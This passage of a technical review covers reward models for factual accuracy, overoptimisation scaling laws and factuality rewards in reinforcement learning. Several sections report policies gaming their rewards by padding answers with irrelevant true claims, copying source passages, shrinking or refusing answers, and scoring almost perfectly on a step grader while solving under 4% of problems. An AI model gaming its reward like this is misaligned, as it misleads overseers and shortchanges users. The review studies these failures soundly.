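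For the Llama model, accuracy halfway through responses rose to 84.7%, while accuracy at the end hardly changed. Sensitivity to facts improved little, if at all. On the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, the Llama model's score moved from 59.8% to 60.0%, a 32-billion-parameter model's from 72.6% to 73.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 67.6% to 66.5%. The method shows where in a response a model's score changes, but it adds no factual knowledge. On ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics had an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 73.5 for a model of similar size trained on labels for each step.

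The main practical advantage is that training takes less memory and time. PPO normally trains a separate value model to predict how partial responses will turn out, but the running score can make those predictions instead. Using one frozen model for both purposes cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the resulting policy scored about the same.

### Judging each sentence against its sources

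*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that takes a question, an answer and supporting documents, and labels each sentence of the answer. The model first labels whether the documents support the sentence, then reasons about what that implies, and finally labels whether the sentence is true.

The last step is meant to catch answers that are faithful to their source but still false. In the paper's example, an answer says George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, based on a document that says the novel was published that year, but Orwell had finished it in 1948. A reward model that only compares the answer with the document might accept it, because the title, author and year all seem to match.

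Human annotators labelled both faithfulness and truth and explained their decisions, using outside sources where necessary. After supervised training on these labels, the model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for both judgements. This reward alone made the model worse at finding incorrect sentences, because most sentences in the data were correct. An extra reward for identifying incorrect sentences fixed the problem.

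The extra reasoning raised the F1 on incorrect sentences from 0.319, for a model trained on the truth labels alone, to 0.345, but the final model is still a weak detector of individual errors. If its precision and recall are about equal, it finds roughly one incorrect sentence in three, and about two thirds of the sentences it flags are correct. Annotators labelled about 87% of the data as correct. If that share holds for sentences, flagging every sentence as incorrect would give an F1 of 0.23.

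### One wrong claim in twenty

Suppose a response makes twenty claims and one is wrong. The table shows what each method would probably do, based on how it works. No study has compared the methods on such a response.

| Method | If the error concerns a well-known fact | If it concerns an obscure date | How it could miss the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comparison (RightDiff) | Probably finds it, especially if the other response differs only there | Has to guess | The error isn't among the six differences it lists |
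| Search, then one verdict (OpenReward) | Probably finds it | Can find it if the sources cover it | It never searches for that claim |
| Search and check each claim (EAVer) | May judge it from memory | Can find it if the sources cover it | It doesn't extract the claim, or is wrongly confident |
| Running score | Drops at the wrong words | Probably stays about the same | Other changes in the score hide the drop |
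| Sentence labels with documents | May flag the sentence | Depends on the documents supplied | The documents are misleading |

EAVer's results allow a rough estimate of how hard this is even with search. If 30% of the claims in its main test are unsupported, as in its training data, its scores imply that it flags 58% of unsupported claims and about 13% of supported ones. In a response with nineteen supported claims and one unsupported one, it would flag two or three supported claims on average and miss the unsupported one about four times in ten.

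Most of these false alarms would cancel out in a minimal factual pair, because they would occur in both versions, but not between two responses that a policy wrote separately. If EAVer's mistakes are independent, a response with twenty supported claims would score better than one with nineteen only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. A verifier that does well on edited pairs could therefore still give a policy a noisy signal about single errors.

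Combining methods could reduce the amount of searching, but the running score is a poor way to choose which claims to check. The verifier would check errors that the reward model already detects and miss an obscure wrong date, because the date would barely change the score.

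## How sensitivity to facts affects overoptimisation

Every method of scoring responses makes some mistakes, and they do more harm the harder a developer optimises against the scores. A mistake is seldom the reason a response scores best out of four, but it often is when there are a thousand. Responses from a policy trained for a long time with PPO also often owe their high scores to mistakes. The proxy reward, which is the score being optimised, then keeps rising while the gold reward, a more trusted measure of quality, levels off or falls. Training on minimal factual pairs could plausibly delay this, but nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and general chat.

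### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter OpenAI reward model instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. They labelled pairs of responses with this model, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

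They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 for n = 16 and 2.43 for n = 1,000. With the gold reward set to zero at the start, the curves were

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors make it fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

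Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples, with a gold reward of 1. Halving β doubles the peak reward and moves it to d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. With a moderately better reward model, best-of-n can therefore need an impractical number of samples before the gold reward starts to decline. PPO moves much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas best-of-n's divergence grows only with log n.

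Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Proxies reached higher gold rewards when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward at a given distance from the original policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

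None of this measures factual errors. If the gold reward model also gives a wrong date nearly the same score as a right one, a policy could become less accurate without either curve showing it.

### How far a given amount of data will go

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

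√min(log M, K)

While K is below log M, the gain grows in proportion to √K (that is, d), as it does in the early part of the older curves. Beyond that point, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

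Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. This is a reason to care about what the comparisons contain as well as how many there are. The proof also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare doesn't know which responses are better. Someone who builds a minimal factual pair does know, so its limit on the gain need not apply. The experiments did not test whether such pairs exceed that limit.

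### A toy model of facts and style

Suppose each response has a factual quality F and an amount of some style S, such as padding. Both follow standard bell curves and are independent. The reward model's score is aF + bS, while true quality is F − 0.2S, so padding does slight harm. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77. Best-of-16 therefore raises F by an average of

1.77 × a/√(a² + b²)

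and raises S by the same expression with b in place of the a on top. The table also gives the reward model's accuracy on minimal factual pairs, where S is equal, and on random pairs of responses.

| Weights | Change in F | Change in S | Change in true quality | Accuracy, minimal pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 0.18 | 1.76 | −0.18 | 100% | 47% |
| a = 0.3, b = 1 | 0.51 | 1.69 | 0.17 | 100% | 53% |
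| a = 1, b = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 100% | 69% |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 100% | 79% |

All four reward models rank every minimal factual pair correctly, but using the one in the top row makes responses worse. Quality improves only if a is more than a fifth of b. Training on minimal factual pairs can raise a, and training on tie pairs can lower b. Best-of-n depends only on the ratio of a to b, so either kind of training works.

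In this model, optimisation either raises true quality throughout or lowers it throughout. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result, that if a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, optimising the proxy always raises the gold reward, though by less than the proxy rises. The declines in gold reward they observed must therefore have had a cause other than this kind of noise.

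One candidate is a style that does no harm in moderation but a lot in excess. Replace the penalty of 0.2S with 0.1S². The exact solution to the PPO objective shifts the average of F by a/τ and the average of S by b/τ, and the change in true quality works out as

d(α − βd), where α = √2 × a/√(a² + b²) and β = 0.2 × b²/(a² + b²)

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, quality peaks at d = 0.36 with a gain of only 0.025, so almost any optimisation is too much. With a and b both at 1, quality peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5. Halving b then moves the peak to d = 16 and raises the gain to 10. Greater factual sensitivity makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d, but quality still peaks unless b is zero.

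Sensitivity also can't help with facts that the reward model doesn't know. If those account for half the variance in F, then even with b = 0, best-of-16 raises F by 1.25 instead of 1.77. Selecting for factual quality may also worsen qualities that the score leaves out. For example, more informative responses have more chances to be wrong, so coverage may be negatively correlated with factual quality. If the correlation is −0.5, selecting on F alone lowers coverage by 0.88 standard deviations. Policies do exploit factuality rewards. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), one version of the reward made a policy's responses much more precise and detailed, but they won only 45.7% of comparisons with the base model's.

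### Which tests predict overoptimisation

If the toy model is roughly right, accuracy on matched pairs should be a poor guide to overoptimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) in effect tests this in mathematics, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the gold reward.

They took 14 public reward models, nine that score whole solutions and five that score each step. Two policies, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. For each reward model the researchers ran best-of-n at increasing n and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula twice, giving a curve f for the gold reward and a curve g for the proxy. Their measure of overoptimisation is

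γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

over the range of d they tested. If the proxy curve lies above the gold curve by an area of 1, and the area under the gold curve is 2, then γ is 0.5. The measure counts any promised improvement that fails to arrive, so it can be large before the gold reward has started to fall.

γ predicted the results of both best-of-64 and PPO well, with r² above 0.7 for PPO. But finding it for a single reward model took over 500,000 scored solutions, so the team looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They compared 16 designs. The table gives r² for eight of them, the share of the variation in γ between reward models that each test accounts for, with correct answers as the gold reward.

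| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
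| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| The same, averaged over the nine pairs | The same | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The top row is the mathematics part of RewardBench. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can do well by favouring short solutions. When the researchers used a strong reward model instead of correct answers as the gold standard, r² was 0.015 for this design and 0.88 for the design that compares three correct and three incorrect solutions from varied models.

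The evidence for minimal factual pairs is mixed. Removing differences other than correctness made the test more useful, but RM-Bench, which uses the design with three styles on each side, predicted γ only weakly. When Kim and colleagues kept only RM-Bench's same-style comparisons, the closest thing here to minimal factual pairs, r² fell from 0.41 to 0.34. These figures are rough because there were only 14 reward models. The 95% interval around 0.41 is about 0.03 to 0.76, though the interval around 0.94 is narrower, at 0.82 to 0.98.

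The toy model offers an explanation. Same-style pairs show whether a is positive but give no information about b. Restyling a solution changes little besides its length and formatting, whereas solutions from different models vary in many more ways, and so do a policy's own samples. By the team's measure, incorrect solutions from different models were nearly five times as diverse as restyled ones. They also contain a wider range of natural mistakes.

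The tests that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. Requiring every correct solution to outscore every incorrect one predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results, perhaps because PPO depends less on exact ranking. Kim and colleagues conclude that γ is useful for checking a benchmark but shouldn't be the target when designing one. They also have less evidence for PPO, with ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other.

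In code, the test with three varied solutions on each side predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. In safety, its rank correlation was above 0.6, although r² was not significant. RM-Bench's correlation in safety was strongly negative. RM-Bench's developers had reported a positive correlation with PPO results, but from only 12 data points.

The same team had made a related argument a year earlier in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardMATH. This benchmark sets one correct solution against nine incorrect ones from various models, so guessing scores 10%. *AceMath* (2024) notes that accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions had passed 95%, while most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. A small model named Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was near the top on RewardBench,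 but on RewardMATH it scored below the model that came last on RewardBench, and its gold reward soon collapsed in best-of-n sampling. Higher RewardMATH scores were associated with less collapse.

For factual quality, these results suggest testing reward models on several correct and several incorrect responses to each prompt, written by different models and checked against a source. The factuality set in RewardBench 2 already comes close to this. Developers would still need minimal factual pairs to find out why a reward model fails.

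### Reward models with the same accuracy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined how well accuracy predicts the policy that results. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn supplied the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they computed

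share of possible gain = (gold reward gained by optimising the proxy) / (gold reward gained by optimising the gold model)

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore matters, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced policies that differed considerably in quality. The proxies differed only in random label noise. Real reward models also differ in their biases, which could make accuracy even less informative.

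For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when measured on pairs of middling and poor responses. For PPO, it was most predictive on pairs of very good and middling responses, probably because PPO soon makes most of the policy's responses good. Pairing a strong response with a copy containing one or two errors is much closer to that situation than pairing it with a response that is wrong throughout. This favours small errors for PPO, although Wen and colleagues ranked responses by general quality, not factual quality. They also found that adding more responses per prompt improved prediction even when the total annotation budget was fixed, which agrees with Kim and colleagues.

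Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, training is slow however accurate the ranking. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows in proportion to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the policy's responses to one prompt and averaged over prompts. Scores ten times closer together have a hundredth of the variance, so this minimum is 4.6 times as long.

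To test the theory, Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They compared it with five ordinary reward models, using each to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The ordinary models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The gold reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model, whose score variance was 0.11, than with less accurate models whose variance was up to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, one of the proxies beat training directly on the gold reward. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

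This is a problem for a developer who relies on tie pairs alone. If training on ties lowers b from 1 to 0.05 in the toy model while a stays at 0.1, best-of-16 raises F by 1.58 instead of 0.18. But the variance of the scores falls from 1.01 to 0.0125, so PPO may take several times as long unless the developer rescales the rewards. GRPO rescales them automatically, but if a policy gets the same facts right in every response to a prompt, dividing by the small standard deviation of the scores mostly magnifies noise. Training on minimal factual pairs avoids much of this problem by raising a.

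Razin and colleagues also found that different policies did best with different reward models. The best reward model for improving factual accuracy should likewise depend on the policy. A reward model that detects wrong capital cities gives no useful signal to a policy that never gets them wrong, however well the reward model scores on benchmarks.

### Mistakes among the highest scores

Best-of-n depends mostly on the responses with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as

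average quality of the selected response = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

where u is a response's position in the score ranking, from lowest (0) to highest (1), and Q(u) is the average true quality at that position. At n = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1% of responses.

If one response in a hundred contained an impressive invented detail, and the reward model scored these responses above all others, best-of-4 would return one of them 4% of the time, best-of-64 47% and best-of-256 92%. The problem would hardly affect the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because 98% of random pairs contain no such response.

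If true quality has an upper limit and the reward model's errors are independent of it, the effect of best-of-n selection depends on how common very large errors are. With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors, which are more often large, quality reaches a plateau. If the errors have even heavier tails, quality eventually falls back to the average for unselected responses. It can end up even lower if the errors vary most among bad responses. This might happen with fabricated claims, if the reward model scores some of them like expert knowledge and others like nonsense.

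Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a set of programming problems. For three reward models, choosing the best-scoring of several programs was worse than choosing one at random, by up to 17 percentage points. This problem didn't occur on the other four tasks, which included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice tests that require a lot of knowledge. That is mildly reassuring about facts, but a multiple-choice answer is easier to judge than a page of claims, and 32 responses are too few to reveal a defect confined to the top 0.1%.

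Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the measure of the top scores did, scoring 0.97 against 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top scores have the advantage of showing at what n the failures start. To apply this to factual quality, a developer could fact-check the highest-scoring responses instead of a random sample.

### Whether more robust reward models help

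Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, compared ordinary training with a version that adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

They argue that the penalty restrains extreme scores, which they blame for overoptimisation. The explanation is not entirely convincing, because the gradient they give would shrink each score separately, while the penalty they give only pulls the average score towards zero.

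Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each of two reward models, one ordinary and one penalised, and measured the gold reward with a third. The gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the penalised one. This is fairly direct evidence that a change to the reward model can postpone overoptimisation.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork's preference data and used it to train another small policy. Its responses averaged 1,337 characters or tokens (the paper gives no unit), compared with 2,180 with the ordinary reward model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.4% to 9.0%, too small a difference to mean much with 805 prompts.

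Hong and colleagues take higher accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons as a sign that the penalty helps a reward model capture subtle differences. The other columns suggest a different explanation. The last two columns use the same bell-curve estimate as before.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
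| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The penalty weakened the preference for style (b in the toy model), while sensitivity to content (a) stayed the same or fell slightly. The shorter responses are also consistent with this explanation.

In the same study, the ordinary reward model's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 with the gold rankings when the prompts were new but the response-writing models were familiar. The correlation fell to 0.59 when both the prompts and the response-writing models were new. A developer who has one language model write all the edited pairs may therefore get a reward model that works best on that language model's prose.

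Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty and Crome also led to better outputs, though Crome's advantage did not grow with n. None of these three comparisons isolates the effect of sensitivity to facts.

To resist overoptimisation, a reward model needs to detect errors as well as ignore changes in wording. *Reward Under Attack* tested reward models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, but the models often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. A policy trained on their grades learned to score almost perfectly while getting less than 4% of problems right. A policy could similarly exploit a reward model that ignores paraphrasing but misses factual errors.

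### From mathematics to facts

No controlled study appears to have trained reward models with and without minimal factual pairs, run reinforcement learning with each, and counted the factual errors in the resulting policies. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes fairly close. It trains a policy with a learned truthfulness score for each claim and reports better results on factual evaluations that use external sources. However, it tests scoring claims one at a time rather than training a reward model on factual pairs.

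The idea that minimal factual pairs reduce overoptimisation is an inference, mostly from mathematics, and it could fail for two reasons. First, a single factual error usually changes the gold reward less than a mathematical one does. In a biography with twenty claims, a wrong date lowers factual precision by only 5 percentage points, and a fairly small bias towards style could outweigh that. Second, errors about obscure facts are harder for a reward model to detect, so a policy rewarded for sounding specific could make fewer mistakes about well-known facts and more about obscure ones.

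A direct test would take little compute with small models. Researchers could train two reward models from the same base on the same number of pairs, replacing some of one model's ordinary pairs with minimal factual pairs. They would then optimise a policy against each reward model, stopping at several values of d to check the policy's claims against a reference source. They would count right and wrong claims separately for well-known and obscure facts, and note the value of d at which wrong claims start to increase.

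## Reinforcement learning with factuality rewards

Even if a reward had perfect factual sensitivity because its checker labelled every claim correctly, a policy trained hard against it could still get worse. The reward must also determine how much information a response should include and when it should be "I don't know".

The simplest factuality reward is the share of claims that are correct. A response with two safe claims, such as a scientist's profession and nationality, scores 1 if both are correct. A response with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 0.9, although it contains 16 more true claims. Best-of-n would choose the shorter response. With τ = 0.1, the exact solution to the PPO objective would multiply the odds of the shorter response relative to the longer one by about 2.7. Better fact-checking wouldn't help, because both scores are already accurate.

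### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* proposes a reward with three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the response, and F is the number of those claims that VeriScore finds support for on the web. W is 1 if a language model judge prefers the response to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The terms of the reward measure precision, detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

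The paper adds 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, which also weakens the incentive to stop early. The two safe claims now score 0.67 and the longer response 0.86. Adding a claim raises the first term on average if the claim's chance of being correct is above the current F/(T + 1). After two correct claims, a third raises it on average if it is more than 67% likely to be correct, whereas under plain precision it could never raise the score. Some incentive to stop early remains, since cutting a response from 16 correct claims out of 20 to 9 out of 10 raises the first term from 0.76 to 0.82. With a detail weight of λ = 0.1, the full and halved versions score almost the same, at about 1.05 each.

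The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise responses, then trained it with a variant of GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. They cut the time to check a response from two minutes to under five seconds by running VeriScore's steps in parallel. Averaged over six benchmarks, the hallucination rate (the share of unsupported claims) fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The number of correct claims per response rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons.

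That policy trained with λ = 0, so the extra detail came without the detail term. The table compares it with other versions.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
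| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the highest precision but the lowest win rate, because the policy padded its responses with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term mostly fixed this, but with μ = 0.1 the term adds only about as much reward as correcting two errors in a twenty-claim response, and a heavier weight on detail could outweigh it.

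No people judged these responses. VeriScore also supplied both the reward and the main test, though with different underlying models.

### Credit only for responses without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. For each response, a retriever finds relevant passages in web pages collected for the prompt, and a language model checks whether anything in the response contradicts them. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. Saying "I don't know" also receives a reward of 1.

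GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. In a group of four responses with twenty claims each and 0, 1, 1 and 5 errors, the rewards under F/(T + 1) are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.71. Their average is 0.87, so training makes the responses with one error slightly more likely. Under the binary reward, only the error-free response gets a reward above 0, and training discourages a response with one error as strongly as the one with five. The binary reward is therefore very sensitive to the first error but doesn't change with further errors. Like precision, it doesn't depend on how serious an error is. If all four responses contained an error, they would all score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them.

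The binary reward favours short responses too. Under a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy almost eliminates responses with errors and leaves the relative odds of error-free responses unchanged. Suppose a model writes twenty claims 90% of the time and five claims 10% of the time, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right. About 12% of the long responses and 59% of the short ones are free of errors, so training raises the share of short responses from 10% to about 35%.

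Training with Chen and colleagues' binary reward removed little correct content. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per response to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Over two long-form tests, its hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore's graded score as the reward. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the graded one.

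The KL penalty partly explains this result. When Chen and colleagues weakened it, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any general ability fell by more than 10%, which partly guarantees that the binary reward's side effects look small. This rule evidently did not protect the graded policy in the same way, since that policy lost 23% on AlpacaEval. Their graded reward, as they describe it, had no relevance term, which makes it a weaker baseline than the full reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

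*Only Say What You Know* later found almost no difference between binary and graded rewards. It trained four models with each reward and measured F1@K, which counts coverage as well as precision. The two rewards produced scores within a point of each other on every model. Both raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 6.5 points but left Qwen3-8B within half a point of its starting score. These rewards were baselines for the paper's own method, so the researchers may have tuned them less carefully.

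### Five methods on one benchmark

A reproduction of five published methods, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026), raises broader doubts. Two of the methods, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from a fixed set of scored responses. The other three, KnowRL, FAITH and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (called FactGRPO in the reproduction), use reinforcement learning.

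The team first tried each method in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. FLAME, the method from Lin and colleagues that filters factual pairs by how well responses follow instructions, raised the factuality score of a 70-billion-parameter model's biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, compared with a published gain of 5.6. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against the ordinary version, but in the reproduction it was 37.7%. The original reward models were never released and the original judge had been retired, so the team used substitutes, which may account for part of this gap.

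FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, as published. When the team retrained a smaller model without the general conversation data in the original recipe, its score fell by 2.6 points.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on four datasets: biographies, TruthfulQA, fact-seeking requests from AlpacaEval, and SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Figures are percentages.

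| Method | Biography precision | Same, relevant claims only | AlpacaEval precision | TruthfulQA accuracy | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 3.4 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 42.4 | 3.2 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 40.3 | 3.2 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 23.1 | 5.2 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 4.9 |

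No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. Two gains on individual measures were significant, both on biographies after removing irrelevant claims. FAITH's higher precision means little, because training on short answers had reduced its typical biography to about three words. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, but this gain is not significant when K is 23.

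The biggest limitation is that the team trained FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated a small adapter instead of the whole network. Its average reward barely rose, so the experiment is weak evidence of what full training would do. Its poor TruthfulQA result doesn't count against reinforcement learning either, since accuracy had already dropped to 23.6% after the supervised stage.

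The short run can't explain the whole difference, because the results had already diverged after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. That stage raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5% in the original paper, but only from 35.1% to 35.3% in the reproduction. The two studies used different sets of biographies, and the higher starting score may have left less room to improve. The team also trained each method only once, on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

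### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When prompted about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a policy trained without the relevance term responded that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The response's precision term was 0.93, close to the maximum. For every method that produced long responses, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the AlpacaEval requests.

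The reward allows this kind of padding, but the reproduction doesn't show that training caused it. The other methods with long responses had irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of their biographies, so FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range. The filter lowered the untrained model's biography precision by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by only 4.1. On the AlpacaEval requests, though, FactGRPO lost the most precision.

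The filter also removes too much. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels. The drops in precision are therefore upper limits.

When a prompt includes source passages, a policy can produce true claims even more easily by copying them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of text copied from the passages also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%. Answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained the expected short answers less often (27.6%, down from 45.5%).

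A KL penalty kept the rate of copying at its original level but more than doubled refusals, and with a penalty on copying, the model declined 64.5% of questions. Pham and colleagues did better by giving credit only to sentences that the policy wrote itself, that the passages support, and that do more than restate the question. GRPO then compared individual sentences instead of whole answers. In the median test, this reduced the error rate of the policy's own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

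### Rewarding coverage

A reward can also specify what a good answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models list the required and optional points for each question, and a third merge the lists. An answer scores up to 0.8 for covering the required points. The remaining 0.2 comes from optional points, which count only if the answer covers every required point. An answer that covers four of five required points therefore scores 0.64, however many optional points it includes.

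They compared this with a reward that gives credit only if every sentence has support. The strict reward raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers from 21.4% to 41.2%, but lowered coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 0.546, but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and relevance improved both measures over the untrained model, with 27.3% of answers fully supported and coverage at 0.499.

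The strict reward resembles Chen and colleagues' binary one, but it led to a much greater loss of content. One likely reason is that it penalises any unsupported sentence, while the binary reward penalises only contradictions. The strict reward therefore gives no credit for a true statement that the sources don't mention. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also requires support for every claim, and it drops the KL penalty that helped preserve content in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

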